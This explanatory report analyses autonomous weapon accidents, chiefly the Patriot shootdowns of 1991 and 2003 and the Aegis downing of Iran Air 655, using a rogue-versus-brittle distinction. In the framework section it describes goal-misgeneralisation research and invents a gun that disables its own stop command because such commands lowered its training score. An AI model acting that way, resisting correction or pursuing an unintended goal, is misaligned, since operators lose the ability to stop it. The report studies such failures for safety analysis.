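# Rogue machine or brittle machine? What the record of autonomous weapon failures shows

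## What would make a weapon failure rogue, and what would make it brittle

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. This definition covers more old weapons than the term suggests. Wood's *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023) points out that it includes anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radars, and the Phalanx gun, which many navies use against incoming missiles. It also includes loitering munitions, armed drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves in striking a target. There is no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and American policy does not prohibit such weapons. *Defining Autonomy*,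 from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

Some of these weapons have killed people whom nobody meant to kill, and there are two competing explanations for such cases. One is that the machine is rogue, meaning that it works well but pursues a goal nobody gave it. The other is that it is brittle, meaning that it is still doing its assigned job but doing it badly, because its designers did not foresee the situation. People confuse the two. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) studies how such weapons slip out of control. Scharre, who had a leading part in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous systems, traced the fear of robots run amok partly to science fiction and partly to daily annoyances such as an alarm clock set to "p.m." instead of "a.m.", though the alarm clock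 is an example of brittleness.

### From detection to abort

An attack by one of these weapons, in military language an engagement, runs through a series of steps. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, spent more than 35 years working with Patriot, an American missile system for use against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) sets out its decision cycle. Cut a little finer, and widened to other weapons, the cycle looks like this:

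| Step | Question | Where automation enters | What people can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there? | A sensor picks up a signal and software turns it into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and speed | The choice of where to look |
| Classify | What kind of object is it? | Software compares speed, height, shape or emissions with stored or learned patterns | A query of the label, if there is time |
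| Identify | Whose is it? | IFF (identification friend or foe) sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer | Flight plans, radio calls, intelligence |
| Decide | Is it a valid target, and should the weapon fire? | Software ranks threats, then recommends an attack or starts one | Authorisation or a veto |
| Fire | | The weapon launches and steers itself | Little |
| Abort | Should the attack stop? | Software may break off if a check fails | An order to abort in flight |

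Each step uses the output of earlier steps largely unchecked, so a wrong label from the classifier enters the firing decision as if it were correct.

The control modes differ mainly in what happens at the "decide" step. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person steps in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in while it works. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, which is at least nominally on-the-loop control because it fires unless a person stops it.

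A system can be under human control on paper but not in practice. In Scharre's example, a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car only the illusion of control at motorway speed in dense traffic. In Hawley's experience of air defence, the official requirement for "positive human control" could amount to little more than having someone at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The switch position that an accident inquiry records therefore does not settle who, if anyone, was in control. The control mode also does not show how sophisticated a system is, since a thermostat in an empty house is fully autonomous in Scharre's sense.

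### Rogue, brittle and integration failure

The directive's definition of failure covers any loss of intended function. The causes it lists include human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyber-attack and battlefield situations that nobody anticipated. The list is open-ended, but it does not include a machine that competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. The directive also uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or things that commanders did not mean to target, whatever the cause.

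In a **rogue failure**, a system competently pursues an end its operators did not set or had forbidden. Machine-learning researchers have produced small versions of this in the laboratory. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained software agents by trial and error to play a simple video game called CoinRun, with a numerical reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agents had kept their skill but had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

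Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of a behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states and actions τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that sequence if the system is pursuing a goal, averaged over the goals it might have, and p_dev(τ) its probability if the system is a device with no goal. The goal has misgeneralised if the system earns little of the intended reward in new conditions and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). An accident inquiry could not compute these probabilities for an air-defence battery, but it could still ask whether a goal other than the intended one explains the event better than a plain malfunction does.

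A **brittle failure** is one in which a system carries out its intended function but gives wrong outputs in unusual or ambiguous situations. This sense of "brittle" has a long history in air defence. Hawley worked on development studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it was fielded in 1984, and the early studies supported the view that its engagement algorithms were too brittle for automatic use against ordinary aircraft. A contractor's engineer told him that the algorithms came from Safeguard, a missile defence system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to counter a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, where tolerance for risk was very high. Patriot operates in lower, more cluttered air, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Crews were first told not to use automatic mode, and Hawley counts later over-reliance on it among the causes of two shootdowns of friendly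 aircraft in 2003.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when a system plans with an internal model of its surroundings, making that model more accurate should reduce incompetent behaviour, but can also make the system better at pursuing a wrong goal. Better target recognition would therefore repair a brittle weapon but make a rogue one more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues add that a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while incompetence carries only the risk of accidents. Accidents with a loaded missile battery can still be severe, however.

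*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal often produces incompetent behaviour as well, so the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Langosco and colleagues find the separation especially difficult in supervised learning, where software learns from labelled examples. This limits how useful the distinction is for weapons, because much target-recognition software learns this way, and a program that turns pictures into labels has very little that could be called a goal.

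Another possible test is whether a system makes the same error each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of AI models into bias and variance, with error = bias² + variance. Bias measures the tendency to give the same wrong answer, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. The researchers generally put each question to a model at least 30 times. In tests of models from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted, and the researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For weapons, the test can at best count against a rogue reading, when the errors are scattered. Steady errors do not establish a rogue reading, because a radar that mistakes the same steep dive for a missile every time has a high bias but no goal beyond the one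 its makers gave it.

An **integration failure** happens when crew, machine, training and procedures fail in combination, even if no single part is broken. Scharre's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was still flyable, at a normal speed and height, but the pilots misread its signals and stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Hawley calls such events "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term, because in a complex enough system some unexpected combination of events will eventually cause an accident.

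The term "loss of control" is too loose for sorting accidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that in defence alone it can mean an enemy seizing a weapon, information being stolen or a mishap in air combat. Their distinction between misalignment and "pure malfunction" is close to the one between rogue and brittle.

### The failure modes

*Misidentification* means assigning a detected object to the wrong class, such as classifying a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. It often has earlier causes, so an account that ends with misidentification is usually incomplete.

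*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was built, trained or tested for and those in which it is used. War produces such shifts constantly. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms after the software has learned the old ones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, 2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of weapons that use AI for targeting. *Stale data* is a narrower fault in which a particular record, such as an entry in a target list, is out of date, though the software that reads it may be working perfectly.

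*Spoofing* feeds a sensor or receiver false signals that it processes as real, while *jamming* only drowns out the real ones. A spoofed drone may fly to the wrong place without detecting the error. If jamming cuts off a drone's guidance or its link to the operator, what it does next depends on what its designers planned for.

*Mechanical and software faults* are the easiest failure mode to understand and probably an underrated one. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to 0.1 to 0.5. Even at the lower rate, the 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Some errors appear only under particular conditions. In 2007, a group of F-22 fighters lost their navigation and other computer systems when they crossed the international date line, a situation testers had not tried.

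*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. The causes of automation bias lie in the user's experience and confidence, the design of the interface, and the organisation's training and rules. Hawley adds that people are bad at monitoring a system that almost always works. Automation bias leads to failure only when the machine errs, so it nearly always appears alongside another failure mode. Because of this bias, a human in the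 loop cannot prevent every error.

*Goal subversion* is the replacement of the intended goal with another. It can come from within, through a badly specified or learned objective. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire, which then attacks building sites and firework displays. Some of their invented scenarios are hard to classify. One is a drone that tracks aid convoys because it reads them as suspicious. They present this as a misgeneralised goal, but the drone could just as well be misidentifying the convoys. Subversion can also come from outside, through a hijacker. In 2015 two hackers showed that they could take over the steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. A hijacked weapon technically meets the definition of a rogue failure, but it belongs in a separate category because a person chose the new goal.

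Any of these can become a *common-mode failure*, in which one fault makes many copies of a system fail together. Scharre regards this as a central danger of autonomous weapons, because copies of the same weapon have the same flaws.

### Four questions for every case

1. Did the system do what its designers built it to do with that input?
2. Would correct input have prevented the harm?
3. Did the system act to preserve its aim against correction?
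4. Could it represent its operators at all?

"Input" here means all the information behind the decision to fire, including any label that earlier software had attached. If that information was false and the weapon acted on it as designed, that points to a brittle failure. If the information was accurate and the weapon still did harm, the cause may be a fault, a bad rule that people wrote, or the weapon's pursuit of a different aim. The failure is rogue only if the weapon pursued that different aim competently.

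The third question needs a strict definition of resistance, something like disabling the stop command or hiding a target from the crew. A weapon that fires faster than its crew can react has not resisted them, nor has one whose radio link is down.

The fourth question is whether the software represents the people in charge and their power to intervene. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering analysis, links an AI system's avoidance of control to its having a model of its human controller. If a weapon has no such model, its failure to resist is weak evidence of anything, as it would be for a landmine. But the lack of a model does not rule out every kind of rogue failure, because the CoinRun agent had no model of its trainers and still pursued the wrong goal.

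In an invented case, a navy guards a harbour against explosive drone boats with an automatic gun, whose recognition software was trained on pictures taken in summer. One winter night, a rescue launch comes in fast, covered in ice and with a dead transponder. The software labels it a drone boat, and the gun, in automatic mode, opens fire. The officer on watch trusts the label for six seconds, then presses stop, and the gun stops firing.

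The first answer is yes, because the designers built the gun to fire at fast boats with that label. The second is also yes, because the right label would have prevented the harm. The last two are no, because the gun stopped on command and its software represents tracks, labels and a stop signal, but not the officer. This is a brittle failure in which distribution shift led to misidentification and automation bias caused a six-second delay. If the navy had also chosen automatic mode for a harbour full of rescue traffic and never trained the crew for it, there would be a good case for integration failure as well.

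Now suppose the label correctly reads "rescue launch". The gun's software, which learned in simulation to maximise the number of boats sunk, fires anyway. It has also disabled the stop command, because such commands had lowered its score in training. All four answers are now the opposite, so the failure is rogue. Someone on the quay would see much the same thing in both versions and would need the logs to tell them apart.

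Because of that need for evidence, this report covers incidents that an official inquiry has investigated or where several independent reports agree on the main facts. It also covers a few claims that have shaped the debate and need testing, including the 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator, which the person who told it later described as a thought experiment. These criteria favour accidents too public to hide and leave out most near misses and classified failures.

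## Patriot in 1991 and 2003: a clock error and two friendly aircraft

Patriot failed in opposite ways in the two wars against Iraq. In 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first failure came mostly from an arithmetic error, while software, crews, radios and rules all contributed to the other two.

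### Dhahran, 1991

The original Patriot was designed for Europe, where it would face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound and would move every few hours. In the Gulf War it stayed for days beside airfields and ports to intercept Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks near Dhahran, killing 28 people and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounding 97. Alpha Battery, which was guarding the nearby air base, never engaged the missile.

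*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the battery's clock. When Patriot's radar picks up something that resembles a Scud, software predicts where the object should appear next and processes only the radar returns from that area, called the range gate. An object that appears inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses track of the object.

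The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part, using registers only 24 bits long. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100…, which repeats forever, as one third does in decimal. The computer had to cut it short, so its calculated time fell slightly further behind with every tick.

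The size of that loss follows from GAO's figures. In 100 hours the clock ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million times and fell 0.3433 seconds behind:

error per tick = 0.3433 s ÷ 3,600,000 ≈ 0.000000095 s

This is the error one would expect if the computer kept 23 binary digits after the point. One tenth of 2²³ is 838,860.8, and dropping the 0.8 loses 0.8 ÷ 2²³ seconds per tick, or about 0.000000095 seconds (just under a tenth of a microsecond). The error is always in the same direction, so it adds up.

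| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances in the last column are the clock error multiplied by a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The same flaw hardly mattered against the aircraft Patriot was built to shoot down. The gate would have been off by about 9 metres after four hours of operation for an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound.

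The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had refused to do because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama and showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, and because the error grows in proportion to time, that happens after about 20 hours. Nobody in the Army calculated this. Officials assumed the Israelis were unusual in running their batteries for so long, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned all users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud came. The corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the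 system, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

The first of the four diagnostic questions has a mixed answer here. The gate calculation ran as written, but the designers had not intended the clock to drift. With the correct time, the battery could have tracked the Scud, though it might still have missed, since Patriot's hit rate in that war is disputed. Nothing in the software resisted correction or modeled the crew. This was a brittle failure, in which a change in conditions of use made a negligible software fault lethal. It also shows that an automated weapon can cause deaths by failing to fire. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the failure to an earlier cause, the distance between the Army's users and the contractor's programmers.

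### What the Army learned from the Gulf War

The Army was pleased with Patriot after the 1991 war. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step, so crews had used automatic mode against the Scuds, and it seemed to have worked. Hawley heard several anecdotes about near misses with friendly aircraft during the war, but because there was no shootdown, nobody had to investigate them. He believed the Army was heading for trouble. In 1992 he wrote a working paper on the known problems of people supervising automation and urged Patriot's system and training developers to be more cautious, without success. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

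Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the information never reached operator training. Testers assumed that crews would catch the errors but did not check whether they could.

The Army's inquiry and an outside panel of defence experts both later supported Hawley's diagnosis, criticising how far crews had learned to trust the machine, though the evidence that he foresaw the problem is his own account.

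### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British board of inquiry's findings, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), show how the error developed step by step.

Patriot's computer compared the Tornado's flight profile with stored criteria and classified the aircraft as a radar-homing anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat in Iraq.

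A reply to the battery's IFF query would still have prevented the classification, but the Tornado sent none. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, so the fault lay in the aircraft. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF set before engine start and found it in order, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the set had replied to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that may not show up in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew it had failed.

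All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the codes. If the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF transponder, loading them would not have helped. The board still concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The battery's isolation may have contributed to the missing codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. They therefore knew little about the air traffic around them beyond what their own radar showed, and it showed the Tornado as a missile coming straight at them. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both men in the aircraft instantly.

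The board said the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters because the board found that the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

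American investigators gave a simpler explanation. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British board listed the transponder as one of several contributory factors, including a return route planned without regard to the Patriots' positions. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The British account is more convincing because the transponder failure explains why the aircraft was unidentified, but not why the Patriot's broad criteria classified it as a missile.

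By the diagnostic, the misidentification was a brittle failure. The computer did what its designers had built it to do, and a correct label would have prevented the deaths. It did not resist its crew, and it had no model of them that would have let it do so. The wider event was an integration failure, because a dead transponder, missing codes, absent radios and hasty training each removed a chance to catch the mistake.

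### The F-16 that fired back

The next day, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile site. The fear was understandable because Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft and, as Ding notes, pilots disliked flying near them.

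This time a person misidentified the target and decided to fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado had thought they were under attack from an anti-radiation missile, and here their own side really did fire one at a Patriot battery.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Units therefore put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, but left the engagement software in automatic mode. Once the launchers returned to ready, the system would fire at any valid target without a further order.

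Meanwhile, the radars were showing missiles that did not exist. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who lived with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion, describes these ghost tracks in *Blue On Blue* (2004). On one occasion, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but the Army later admitted in an internal report that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

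Just after midnight on 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from the area around Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence of events from Central Command's summary. One battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected what it thought was a missile and concluded that the battery was its target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Riggs's unnamed Army sources add that the display showed a launch point in Iraq and a point of impact on the second battery, and that the track looked unlike the earlier ghosts.

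The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. With the launchers at ready, the system fired. Two missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed White.

Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to Central Command, the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley, the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor flew towards a ballistic missile that was not there, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". Ding describes a mechanism that may reconcile the two accounts. When several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the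 same aircraft, their pulses could generate a false missile track. The F/A-18 would then have caused the track, even though the track described a missile that did not exist.

If that is right, the agreement between the batteries was very weak evidence of a missile. Matching reports from independent sensors are good evidence, but these two radars would have created the same ghost between them, a common-mode failure that also made the operators more confident. This can probably never be confirmed because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. American Patriots had also gone without recorders in 1991.

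The diagnostic gives a split result because the tracking software did not do what its designers wanted, while the launch logic did. The launchers would not have fired without the false track. They showed no resistance to commands, holding fire on standby and firing at ready. But the software represented only the launchers' state and could not represent what the director meant by the order. The false track was a brittle failure. It led to a launch through an integration failure, because the improvised safety measure depended on everyone remembering that "ready" now meant "fire".

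### The argument over the reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director. According to Hawley, the board reasoned that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after the launch.

Some of what is known about that night supports the board. A tab on the console showed a target's speed, which would have let the crew tell a missile from an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles had launched before anyone could check it. On the display of another battery about 100 miles to the south, the symbol for White's companion aircraft changed to that of a missile. That battery also had orders to launch, but its officers waited, looked at the flight data and held their fire, Riggs's sources told him. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated procedures for bringing the battery that fired to launch status. This finding comes from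 NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworded copy of an NBC story, and Central Command's summary did not explain the violation.

Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias. He argues that the crews in both shootdowns did what they had been trained to do and what their commanders had encouraged. He traces the errors to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Some of his best evidence comes from the Army's own inquiry, which criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and, as Hawley quotes it, called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a low standard.

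Hawley's argument is the more convincing one, at least on the abort. White's father said that his son had less than ten seconds between seeing the launch and being hit, which left the director very little time to recognise the mistake and reverse it. The battery that held its fire was further back and had longer to look. Its officers showed that a crew could catch the error, but doing so took time and a willingness to act against the display. The ambiguous order is harder to excuse, but even there a reprimand would have punished one officer for misreading a mix of modes that commanders had improvised within the previous ten days. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

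### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But American units made 11 engagements in all, and the other two, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft.

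A system with a very low error rate can produce both results when the base rate is low, meaning that real targets are a small share of everything the system detects. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, more than 4,500 for each missile.

Let *p* be the chance that a friendly sortie ends in a Patriot engagement. The expected number of false engagements is 41,000*p*. If the batteries also engage all nine real missiles, then

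share of engagements that are false = 41,000*p* ÷ (41,000*p* + 9)

| Chance of error per friendly sortie | Expected false engagements | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The third row shows what happened. The batteries avoided this error on 99.995% of friendly sorties, yet nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. A peacetime test would probably miss an error rate that low, since 1,000 friendly flights would have less than a 5% chance of producing even one false engagement.

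Counting sorties understates the number of chances for error, because several batteries could see the same aircraft. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every unit had seen every sortie, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and two shootdowns would mean an error rate below one in a million.

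These are averages, and the risk was uneven. An aircraft with a working transponder on a route away from the batteries was in almost no danger, while one descending towards a battery with a dead transponder was in great danger. False labels were also much more common than false engagements. The day after White's death, the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and its crew did nothing because they no longer trusted the system.

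The Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, but Iraq probably launched none during the war. Such missiles normally come from aircraft, and according to The National Interest's *Fact*, Iraqi jets never counter-attacked. If Iraq launched none, every such label was wrong, however well the software matched flight profiles, and tighter criteria could only have reduced the number of false labels. The crew could not have been certain on the third day of the war that Iraq would launch none, but the people who set the criteria could have allowed for that possibility.

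The calculation also shows why anyone would want the automatic mode. The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. With 900 incoming missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would make up 0.2% of engagements, and a crew that stopped to check each track might let many missiles through. Patriot's settings suited an attack on that scale much better than they suited the 2003 war.

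### Putting people back in

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this largely removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile rarely leaves time to ask for permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. Commanders also barred crews from using fully automatic launcher settings and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. Mode 4, the encrypted version, had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had ever found the will to fix it.

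A later modification, called Weapon Safe, required the operator's explicit consent for each engagement. Hawley describes it in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) as a better solution than launchers on standby. It would have prevented the misunderstanding over "ready", but it would have done much less for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down chose to fire based on a wrong label and had little other information. Consent adds little unless the crew has information besides the label, which is why the Defense Science Board also wanted better links between Patriot and other air-defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

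The Army then tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults exposed in 2003, along with a larger command post for engagement decisions. Hawley's team observed the preparations and found that crews were completing their training events without reaching the required performance. Lost connections and badly matched tracks were still common in the test, and Hawley reports that engagements of friendly aircraft were too.

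## Aegis in 1988 and 2024: an Iranian airliner and an American fighter

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It connects a long-range radar called SPY-1 to the ship's tracking computers, the screens in its combat information centre, and its missiles. Two Aegis cruisers have shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them. In 1988 the crew of USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after paying too little attention to the accurate data their computers held about the flight. In 2024 USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter because its crew placed too much trust in faulty equipment that had failed to identify the plane.

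### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. Civil and military aircraft used the airport, and standing orders required American ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The crew had a timetable of airline flights, but Flight 655 left 27 minutes late.

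| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | What the computers recorded | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 feet, transponder Mode 3, code 6760 | Mode 3, code 6675 |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, Mode 3 only | Mode 2, code 1100: an F-14 fighter |
| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | A descent between 25 and 20 miles |
| 10:23 | 15 | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
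| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,800 feet and falling, 445 knots |

Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible air threat. For much of that time he was occupied with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and equipment to the floor. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor, killing everyone on board.

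The false F-14 report began with the transponder. Any aircraft may answer an IFF query in Mode 3, but Mode 2 is military, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped for it. American intelligence associated Mode 2 code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The ship's identification supervisor read that code on a separate IFF display, which accepted replies only from a set distance. This range gate did not follow the aircraft the supervisor had selected, but stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The weather that day carried signals unusually far over the water, so Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have sent the reply.

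Crew members, not the main computers, attached the code to the airliner. They repeated "F-14" over the ship's voice circuits, and an operator typed it onto the large screens. One officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On USS *Sides*, 18 miles away, two sailors had recognised the aircraft as a regular passenger flight. They recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it.

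The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The altitudes Rogers heard were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began calling out that it was losing height, and was reportedly yelling by the end. The coordinator's own console would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have called out only the range, which was falling, and that others mistook it for altitude. Some of the crew also misremembered the timing. One controller recalled 7,800 feet, which was the height of the falling aircraft 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

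### The reused track number

Someone on *Vincennes* may also have been reading another aircraft's data. *Vincennes* first gave the airliner track number 4474, while *Sides* reported it over a shared data link as 4131. The *Vincennes* computers correctly matched the two tracks to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British warship *Manchester* joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on *Vincennes* who then asked for 4474 would have got the wrong aircraft's height and speed.

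Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the link because two aircraft never shared the number 4131, but a person could still have used the old number, 4474. *Machine Failing* cites a reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, in which the crew asked about 4474 and received data on an aircraft landing on a carrier. This would explain why several people reported a descent.

The tapes give this theory some support. They show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner at 445 knots, about 60 knots faster than any speed the computers recorded for it before the missiles hit. But 4474 was then above 11,000 feet, which does not match the 7,800 feet the supervisor also remembered. Investigators also could not recover what Rogers and his two senior advisers had called up on their consoles,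 so the theory remains unproven.

### Whether the machine worked

Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers' data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Its radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. People had to identify the aircraft, and they got it wrong. Time's *blaming men not machines* reported the leaked findings in much the same way.

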